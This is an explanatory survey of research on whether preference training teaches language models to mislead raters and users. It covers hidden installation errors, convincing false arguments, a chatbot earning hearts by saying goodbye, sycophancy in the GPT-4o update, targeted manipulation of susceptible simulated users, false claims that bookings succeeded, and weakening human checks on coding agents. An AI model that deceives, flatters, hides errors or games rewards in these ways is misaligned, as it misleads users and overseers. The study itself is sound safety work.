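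A detector that checks answers individually may also miss the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found spread across many innocent-looking pairs. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, addressed this case in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. During preference training, they penalised the model when its preference for the winning answer depended on an internal signal associated with sycophancy. The penalty therefore targeted the reason for the preference rather than agreement itself. This reduced sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference pairs or harming general ability. Methods that changed only the data or the training loss failed.

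## Does training make errors harder for raters to catch?

In the worked example of how much checking would be enough, raters who checked chose the correction 95% of the time. Training might lower that figure by making wrong answers more likely to pass raters' checks. Raters could then work as hard as before and still approve more mistakes.

Suppose raters check a share *v* of wrong answers, a check catches the error with probability *c*, and raters approve an unchecked wrong answer with probability *u*. The false approval rate is then

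(1 − *v*) × *u* + *v* × (1 − *c*)

This rate can rise because people check less, because errors look better at a glance, or because checks catch fewer errors. An employer can pay raters to check more often, but that does little good if the checks no longer work. In the earlier example, where half of the raters checked, training at β = 4 cut agreement with the mistaken user from 20% to 3%. If the raters who checked had chosen the correction only 60% of the time, the same training would have raised agreement to 36%, even though just as many raters checked.

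### Raters who see only part of the work

In an early case, a simulated robot trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping objects when it wasn't. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method, an early form of RLHF in which a person chose between pairs of short video clips. About 900 choices taught one simulated robot to do a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, gives the technical account. The robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, and the person couldn't tell from a flat picture how far apart they were. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

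Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases. In their model, a rater sees part of what an assistant did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the work on that basis. Training then maximises how good the work looks on average, *J*ₒ, instead of how good it is, *J*. The two differ by

*J*ₒ − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

where *E*⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work and *E*⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it.

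Suppose the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the behaviour that is best. The one that looks best has a higher *J*ₒ and a lower *J*, so it must have a larger *E*⁺, a smaller *E*⁻, or both. If *E*⁺ is larger, the assistant has gained approval by making the rater overestimate its work more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If *E*⁻ is smaller, the assistant has reduced the rater's underestimation by doing worse work, which they call overjustification. Their theorem assumes that the same work always looks the same to the rater.

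In one example, an assistant installs software and can discard error messages before the rater reads the log. When the log doesn't mention a program, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation. A rater who seldom suspects hiding will prefer a log that omits the program to one that shows an honest error message, so training will teach the assistant to hide errors. More suspicion helps, but it can cause a different problem. In another example, a program missing from the log has usually been installed successfully, and a rater who distrusts such omissions trains the assistant to fill the log with unwanted detail. Experiments with a simulated rater matched these predictions almost exactly.

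The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. It is especially unlikely when training is repeated, because each round changes the assistant and makes raters' knowledge of it outdated. The theory doesn't predict how large the effect would be with real raters.

### What happened when people judged a trained model

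In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged language models' answers before and after the models were trained. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers used Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, both small by current standards.

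The researchers trained the reading model in two separate ways. One used a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

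Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already dropped people who blindly agreed with the model or worked carelessly in a practice round. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about people who don't check answers, but it is well suited to testing whether careful raters catch fewer errors after the model is trained.

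| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right. For programs, raters' approval rate and their rate of wrong verdicts both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the extra approvals went to programs that didn't work. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters misjudged its reading answers more than half the time. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise can't be explained by the trained model making its mistakes on harder questions.

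The raters don't seem to have put in less effort. When judging programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. This is weaker evidence, because the time limit kept them from spending longer and time spent doesn't show how closely they read.

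Training changed the wrong answers in ways that defeated particular checks. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

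After training, the model's programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on tests. In one case, a program passed every test the rater had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs like it often failed the first test a rater tried.

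Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy then improved, and the false approval rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the trained model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it was little better than guessing.

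### What the reward model never saw

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard, and others treated it as standard too. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about unstable training, cites the 9.4-point rise in approval alongside a 1.8-point fall in correctness and calls the study a "real-world demonstration" of its own argument.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious problems in the code, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in 2026 on the blog track of the conference where the original paper appeared. The reading task depended on a story, but during training the reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check it against the story.

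The model in training didn't see much of the story either. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but the code cut each one to fewer than 500. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information, and it judged about 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The model in training could only guess at these, but it could still learn to argue well for its guesses. When the researchers reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

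They then fixed these problems and repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup they had found that accuracy fell slightly while the reward rose.

That comparison changed several things at once, so the critics also ran Llama 3.1 with the cut stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so reward hacking, by their definition, had disappeared even though the two main faults were back. This doesn't fit their claim elsewhere that those faults entirely explain the hacking. It also doesn't show that the arguments had become harmless, because the reward rose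 while accuracy barely improved, and the model may have learned to argue more persuasively without being right more often. The critics didn't test those arguments on people because they were mainly investigating whether accuracy improved.

Jiaxin Wen, the original paper's first author, and co-authors defended the design, replying that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check an answer against a long article. They still considered the misleading behaviour unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

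The defence has some merit. A rater who never opens the source can't reward accuracy any better than a reward model that never receives the source, and developers do collect ratings from such people. But the raters in the experiment had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to stand in for. Readers would also have struggled to discover this from the paper, because a table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs but also from those of the main model, which did receive part of it.

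### How much of the result survives?

The human measurements still hold after the re-examination. People approved more wrong answers from the trained models, after checking for about as long as before. The study therefore still shows that a model trained on an automatic reward can learn to produce errors that people miss. It no longer supports the claim that ordinary training on human feedback does this by default, or any estimate of how large the effect would be in a well-built system.

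The programming result has fewer known faults. The experiment's code left most problems whole but cut off about a third of them. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. A bigger weakness is that the reward came from two easy tests instead of a reward model trained on human ratings. It is unsurprising that this training produced programs that passed easy tests, but useful to know that they also passed tests raters wrote later.

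Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Their doubt is about hired raters, whose feedback they consider importantly different from users'. Users, for example, often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Experiments in which models learned deception from simulated users are therefore better evidence about thumbs-up ratings than about hired raters.

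Their rerun also shows that an imperfect reward doesn't necessarily teach a model to mislead. The general reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which favour answers that agree with some mistaken users, yet training on it greatly improved accuracy once both models were given the story. When a model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, answering correctly may be the easiest way to earn a high score. The risk of training a model to mislead is greatest when the model often can't find the right answer and raters can't tell that its answer is wrong.

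### Are the remaining errors harder to catch?

Later studies have looked at other models, though they measure somewhat different things. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. On a test set about shopping advice, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. These could plausibly hide errors from raters, but counting them doesn't establish how many errors raters missed.

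Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether explanations help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. They used three AI models as raters and compared them with 19 undergraduates on 40 mathematics problems. The AI raters agreed moderately with the students. The students were slightly less accurate with explanations (80.9%) than without them (83.6%).

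To avoid rewarding a rater who simply accepts everything from a good model, the researchers first had raters judge each answer without its explanation. This divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly. They then measured how often raters were correct after reading the explanation, and averaged the four groups with equal weight:

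*v*_bal = ¼ (*v*_FP + *v*_TN + *v*_FN + *v*_TP)

FP stands for wrong answers the rater initially accepted, TN for wrong answers initially rejected, FN for right answers initially rejected, and TP for right answers initially accepted. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The accuracy of two open models rose by up to 56 percentage points during post-training, but this score changed little. On school mathematics problems, raters who read Tulu3.1-8B's explanations caught 71.7% of the errors in the FP group before preference training and 60.2% afterwards. This result is only suggestive, because the raters were AIs and the FP group must have shrunk as the model improved. AI judges also supplied most of the preference pairs for the Tülu 3 family, so the drop can't be blamed on careless people.

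The same researchers compared seven models of different sizes, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. The more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Stronger models may explain their mistakes more convincingly, but they also get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are probably on harder ones. Separating the answers that raters first judged wrongly from those they first judged correctly only partly corrects for this difference in difficulty.

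Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, tested how well ten people could catch errors in image descriptions written by three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers selected 100 sentences with errors from each version and mixed them so that participants didn't know which version had written which. Participants caught 70% of the original model's errors. They caught 60% of the errors from a second version, which was rewarded only for correct answers, and took slightly longer. They caught 77.2% of the errors from a third version, whose training penalised errors more heavily on questions that people found hard to check.

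The reward for the second version didn't use human preferences, so flattering careless raters can't explain the fall from 70% to 60%. With only 100 errors per version, some of the fall may be chance. Training may also have removed easy errors faster than hard ones. Wen and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing errors on the same questions, but Pang and colleagues judged each version on its own mistakes.

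Even when training makes errors harder to catch, readers can miss fewer errors overall if training also makes them rare enough. On Pang and colleagues' test questions, training for correctness cut the error rate from about 39% to 23%. If people missed 30% of errors before training and 40% afterwards, as they did with the image descriptions, they would miss about 9 errors per hundred answers instead of 12. This is only a rough guide, because the error rates and the miss rates come from different tasks. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the models were wrong about as often after training as before, and people caught fewer of their mistakes, so people missed more errors overall.

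## What happens when models are trained on users' feedback?

The hired raters in the experiments on misleading answers had time set aside for judging and earned more when they judged correctly. A user who rates an answer to their own question usually has other things to do and tends to react at once. If an assistant tells the man with the sore back that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, he can give the answer a thumbs-up within seconds. A bleed may take weeks to appear, and by then he is unlikely to change his rating.

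Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out another difference. A user's messages contain clues about the person who will rate the answer, so training on user feedback can produce an assistant that pleases different people in different ways. When hired raters judge the answers, the prompt normally contains nothing about them, so training can only favour what pleases raters on average. This limit doesn't apply when hired raters hold the conversation themselves, as the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF did.

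Users also rate only a small share of messages. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that users put a heart on about one chatbot message in a thousand. A developer who trains on hearts relies on the few messages that users reacted to, which may be quite unlike the rest.

### Rating answers to your own question

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than ratings from independent raters. A rater may favour an answer that agrees with a mistaken user because agreement seems kinder, even if the rater doesn't share the mistake. A rater may also hold the same false belief and choose the answer that matches it, which they call self-agreement. People who rate answers to their own questions nearly always hold the belief that the question expressed, while a stranger may not.

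Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 70% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 20% of the time. If the user who holds the belief rates the answers, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons. If strangers rate them and 30% share the belief, it wins 35%. For an assistant that initially agrees 20% of the time, training at β = 4 would raise agreement to 88% in the first case and cut it to 2% in the second. But if 80% of strangers shared the belief, the agreeing answer would win 60% of comparisons, and training would raise agreement to 56%. If self-agreement is the main problem, independent raters protect well against unusual mistakes but poorly against popular ones.

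Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and there doesn't seem to be a published direct test. The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who compared preference datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, which fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. HH-RLHF fits less well, because its crowdworkers wrote their own messages while playing the part of a user, yet only slightly preferred such agreement. People playing a part may not believe what they type, so perhaps holding the belief matters more than writing the prompt. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by having people rate pairs of answers to their own questions, having strangers rate the same pairs, and training a reward model on each set of ratings.

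### A cost that the user doesn't pay

In the earlier example, a five-minute check saved the user only 2.4 minutes on average. Counting later users' losses as well can make the check worthwhile.

Suppose a thumbs-up for a wrong answer raises the chance of the same mistake by one in a million in each of ten million later answers. It then causes about ten more mistakes, which waste 600 minutes if each takes up an hour of someone's time. The check had a 4% chance of catching an error (0.05 × 0.8) and so preventing the thumbs-up, which means it would save other people an average of 24 minutes. A five-minute check would therefore save everyone together 26.4 minutes on average, but the only person who can do it would save just 2.4 of those minutes and sensibly skips it. Economists call a harm that falls on other people in this way an externality.

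The user could avoid the harm without losing anything by rating only answers they have checked. Few people are likely to think of this, though, and it wouldn't help if the developer also treats continued use as approval.

Random errors in unchecked ratings would largely cancel out over thousands of users, but a preference shared by people who haven't checked, such as a liking for agreement, would not. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which makes it a useful signal. But users can only mark down the errors they notice, so a wrong answer that convinces everyone is rated as highly as a right one.

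### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Some feedback doesn't require people to make a judgment. A programmer who keeps a suggested edit has in a sense approved it, perhaps without reading it. A developer who waits to see whether the edit passes the next round of tests learns more about whether the code works, but conversations usually have no such test.

Han and colleagues at Meta tested how training on a light reaction, a heart on a chatbot's answer, affects a model in use with real users. They took a million examples from the company's chatbot, a tenth of which had a heart on the answer, and trained a reward model to predict the hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, which came from annotators' judgments, but each gave a different weight to the predicted hearts. The researchers randomly assigned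 users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. In the table, helpfulness is the change in the helpfulness reward model's score.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts stayed rare, rising from about 1 to 1.28 per thousand messages in the aggressive version. The moderate version's increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. The paper's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. Safety scores also dropped somewhat in both versions.

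Both trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers were about as long as before. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts from users increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The aggressive version therefore began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes on every turn.

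This is reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Han and colleagues could spot it because a chatbot that keeps trying to leave is obviously odd. It would be much harder to notice a chatbot earning hearts with comforting falsehoods. Users did give hearts to factual answers that they perceived as correct, but the resulting reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues advise developers to use the reward model alongside separate checks on factuality and other qualities. The experiment didn't measure whether the trained versions agreed with more false beliefs.

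They also propose using the reward model to decide which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A company could therefore select for approval without running a live test.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI also had trouble with user approval in April 2025, after it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's description, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

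OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, the company explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory, and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested individually. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

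OpenAI calls this an "early assessment", and its account describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The explanation is at least consistent with the arithmetic of combining rewards, where the total gap between agreeing and correcting is a weighted sum of the separate gaps. Suppose the primary reward favours correction by 0.5 and the reward from thumbs ratings favours agreement by 1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total gap is −0.2 for agreement, so a little training makes agreement rarer. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is +0.1, so training makes agreement more common, although neither the users nor the primary reward has changed.

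The update mostly did well in testing before its release. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

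*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the live test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, though the warning sounds much less vague in the employees' account. The reporters also write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This agrees with the company's published explanation but isn't independent confirmation, since both come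 from inside OpenAI.

The added reward probably doesn't fully explain the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, its default model before the April update, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Sam Altman, the chief executive, called that version too sycophantic as well. OpenAI wrote in its first account that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, so user feedback may have affected the March version too, but neither account establishes this.

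Some users began complaining about the flattery as soon as the update reached everyone. Flattery may be pleasant in one answer but tiresome over a weekend, or the people who complained may have had different tastes from those in the live test. OpenAI says user feedback helped it identify the problem after release. People can push back against blatant sycophancy, but a milder version might have passed the live test and remained in use.

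OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when live tests look good, to add sycophancy tests, and to invite volunteers to try some models early. It did not promise to stop training on user feedback, but its first account said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Users of the sycophantic version were more likely to return, and at Meta, people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. Measuring satisfaction by how many users return could therefore have favoured the same update.

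The commercial pressure has continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less, and some of them found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users and shared a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. It isn't clear from their reporting how many of these crises a different training signal would have prevented.

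### Repeated training on simulated users

Before either of these cases became public, Williams and colleagues had tested what training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might lead a model to do. They used simulated users because repeatedly deploying a model that could learn to harm people would be expensive and hard to justify. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model rated the conversations good or bad, and the researchers trained the model on the best and worst of them. They then repeated the process with the new version. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from individual ratings and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

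The experiment had four settings. In the first, users in therapy-like conversations wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rewarded the assistant for encouraging them. In the second, users asked whether to try something risky for the first time. In the third, they asked political questions that revealed their own views. In the fourth, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure.

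When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged harmful plans, left out their risks and endorsed extreme political opinions. When a booking failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. This false claim is the most relevant example for checking, because the user rewards a report that they cannot check at the time. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also behaved worse after such training.

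The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible, while the rest gave sensible ratings. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour among the susceptible users and behaved properly with everyone else.

So few people may be enough because the training formulas adjust the answers to each prompt separately. Suppose 2% of users prefer the harmful answer 90% of the time and everyone else prefers it 20% of the time. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two groups, the harmful answer wins only 21% of comparisons, and training at β = 4 cuts its share of the model's answers from 20% to about 0.1%. If the prompts do distinguish them, training cuts that share to about 0.1% for most users but raises it above 99.9% for the susceptible ones. In this idealised calculation, the result for susceptible users doesn't depend on how rare they are.

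Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This helped in several cases. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

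Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the damage even without the safeguards. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training. Having the model reason before it answered did not help either. Its reasoning almost never led it to drop the harmful advice and usually justified the advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues admit that their simulated feedback isn't representative of real feedback in every setting. They describe one setting, in which trying something risky reliably leads to a good experience and a better rating, as unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of users who reward harmful answers is plausible, and the 2% result suggests that a minority is enough. But this argument also depends on the model being able to recognise that minority. In the main experiment, the model's background information implied that susceptible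 users were gullible or overdependent. The result held when the model wasn't told this, but the simulated users still differed from others in a consistent way. Real people's ratings are noisier, and a company would normally combine them with other rewards, as Meta and OpenAI did.

Williams and colleagues also saw support in Wen and colleagues' experiment with real raters, which they expected to understate the effect user feedback could have. That support is weaker now, because Micah Carroll, one of Williams's co-authors, later co-wrote a re-examination of Wen and colleagues' code that showed serious faults in the reading experiment. Williams and colleagues' simulation is good evidence that training on exploitable feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often real users give such feedback.

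### What do real users approve of?

Some evidence on that comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. (Mrinank Sharma, then at Anthropic, also led the 2023 study of crowdworkers' choices.) The paper looked for disempowerment, which it defines as a person's beliefs becoming inaccurate, their value judgments ceasing to be their own, or their actions no longer fitting their values.

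A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential. Beliefs are at risk, for example, when the assistant confirms a delusion. Value judgments are at risk when a user lets the assistant decide what is right, and actions are at risk when a user hands over personal decisions or sends the assistant's messages unedited. One Claude model removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

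Severe cases were rare, as the table shows, but mild ones appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary. The approval columns come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compare the share of thumbs-up ratings with the sample average. The last column covers conversations with signs that the harm had occurred.

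| What was at risk | Severe potential | Approval, moderate or severe potential | Approval, signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. This held across topics, so differences in how people rate, say, conversations about relationships and conversations about code don't fully explain it. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

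Approval fell below average once users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. Part of this reversal follows from how the researchers found such cases. They looked for signs such as regret, as when someone sent a message the assistant had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". People who have just expressed regret are naturally less likely to give a thumbs-up.

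Users who had adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations, even when they appeared to have acted on those beliefs. Most of them said they still held the beliefs, so they had no reason to give a lower rating. This is the study's most worrying result for the loop between training and checking. Collecting ratings after the consequences would help when someone regrets sending a message, but not when they never discover a mistake.

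The transcripts also contain some indirect evidence about checking. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically asked for confirmation and built on it when they got it. They rarely tested the claims against reality, at least in the chat.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the trend. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models may also have left users with fewer simple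 failures to complain about, so the remaining problems made up a larger share of the ratings. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models. The trend is therefore weak evidence that training made the models worse.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, which bears more directly on training. They had Claude models write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected those that scored best with a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

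The reward model didn't show the strong preference that users' raw thumbs ratings would suggest, so a bias in those ratings need not carry over into the reward a developer uses. But it also did little to discourage such answers. If a developer added a reward based on thumbs ratings, this reward model would barely offset it on prompts like these. The prompts were artificial, however, and the model that graded the answers sometimes classed identical advice differently when the answer added a phrase such as "but you know best".

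## Do people check less as they use AI more?

About a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults surveyed in 2026 said they use AI every day, according to figures cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people who talked to a chatbot over repeated sessions. Most experiments on over-reliance last a single session, so they can't show how daily use affects checking.

People might check less over time out of habit, because better models deserve more trust, or because they lose the skill needed to find errors. The evidence suggests people examine a smaller share of AI work as they use AI more, though some also step in more often. Much of this evidence comes from programming, where software records what people approve.

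### What earlier research on automation found

Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before language models existed, often with aircraft cockpits in mind. They distinguish complacency, which is watching an automatic system too little to notice its failures, from automation bias, which is following its wrong advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) links complacency to missing advice and automation bias to incorrect advice. The man taking warfarin would show complacency if he didn't notice that an assistant had failed to mention the interaction with ibuprofen, and automation bias if he took ibuprofen because the assistant called the combination safe.

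Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people supervise an automatic monitoring system that sometimes missed faults. When people also had other tasks to do by hand, they caught far fewer of the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability changed.

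*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. Someone who asks an assistant for a fact while writing a report has competing tasks of this kind. A paid rater who only judges answers is more like the people who only monitored the automation, so findings about busy users may not apply to raters.

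Wickens and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct performance, when people have had no warning. People often become more careful once they notice a failure, as in the studies of algorithms that Shaw and Nave cite. A failure that nobody notices looks like another success, so it doesn't make people more careful.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands as well as writing code. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked all users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9%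 of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but neither figure measures checking. People may let the agent run freely and then review the finished code line by line, or approve every action without reading any of them. They also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

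The new and experienced users may have been different people. The data on approvals cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the analysis five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence of inattention. Users approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. The contrast suggests that experience with the agent hasn't made people accept everything it proposes.

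The same report describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

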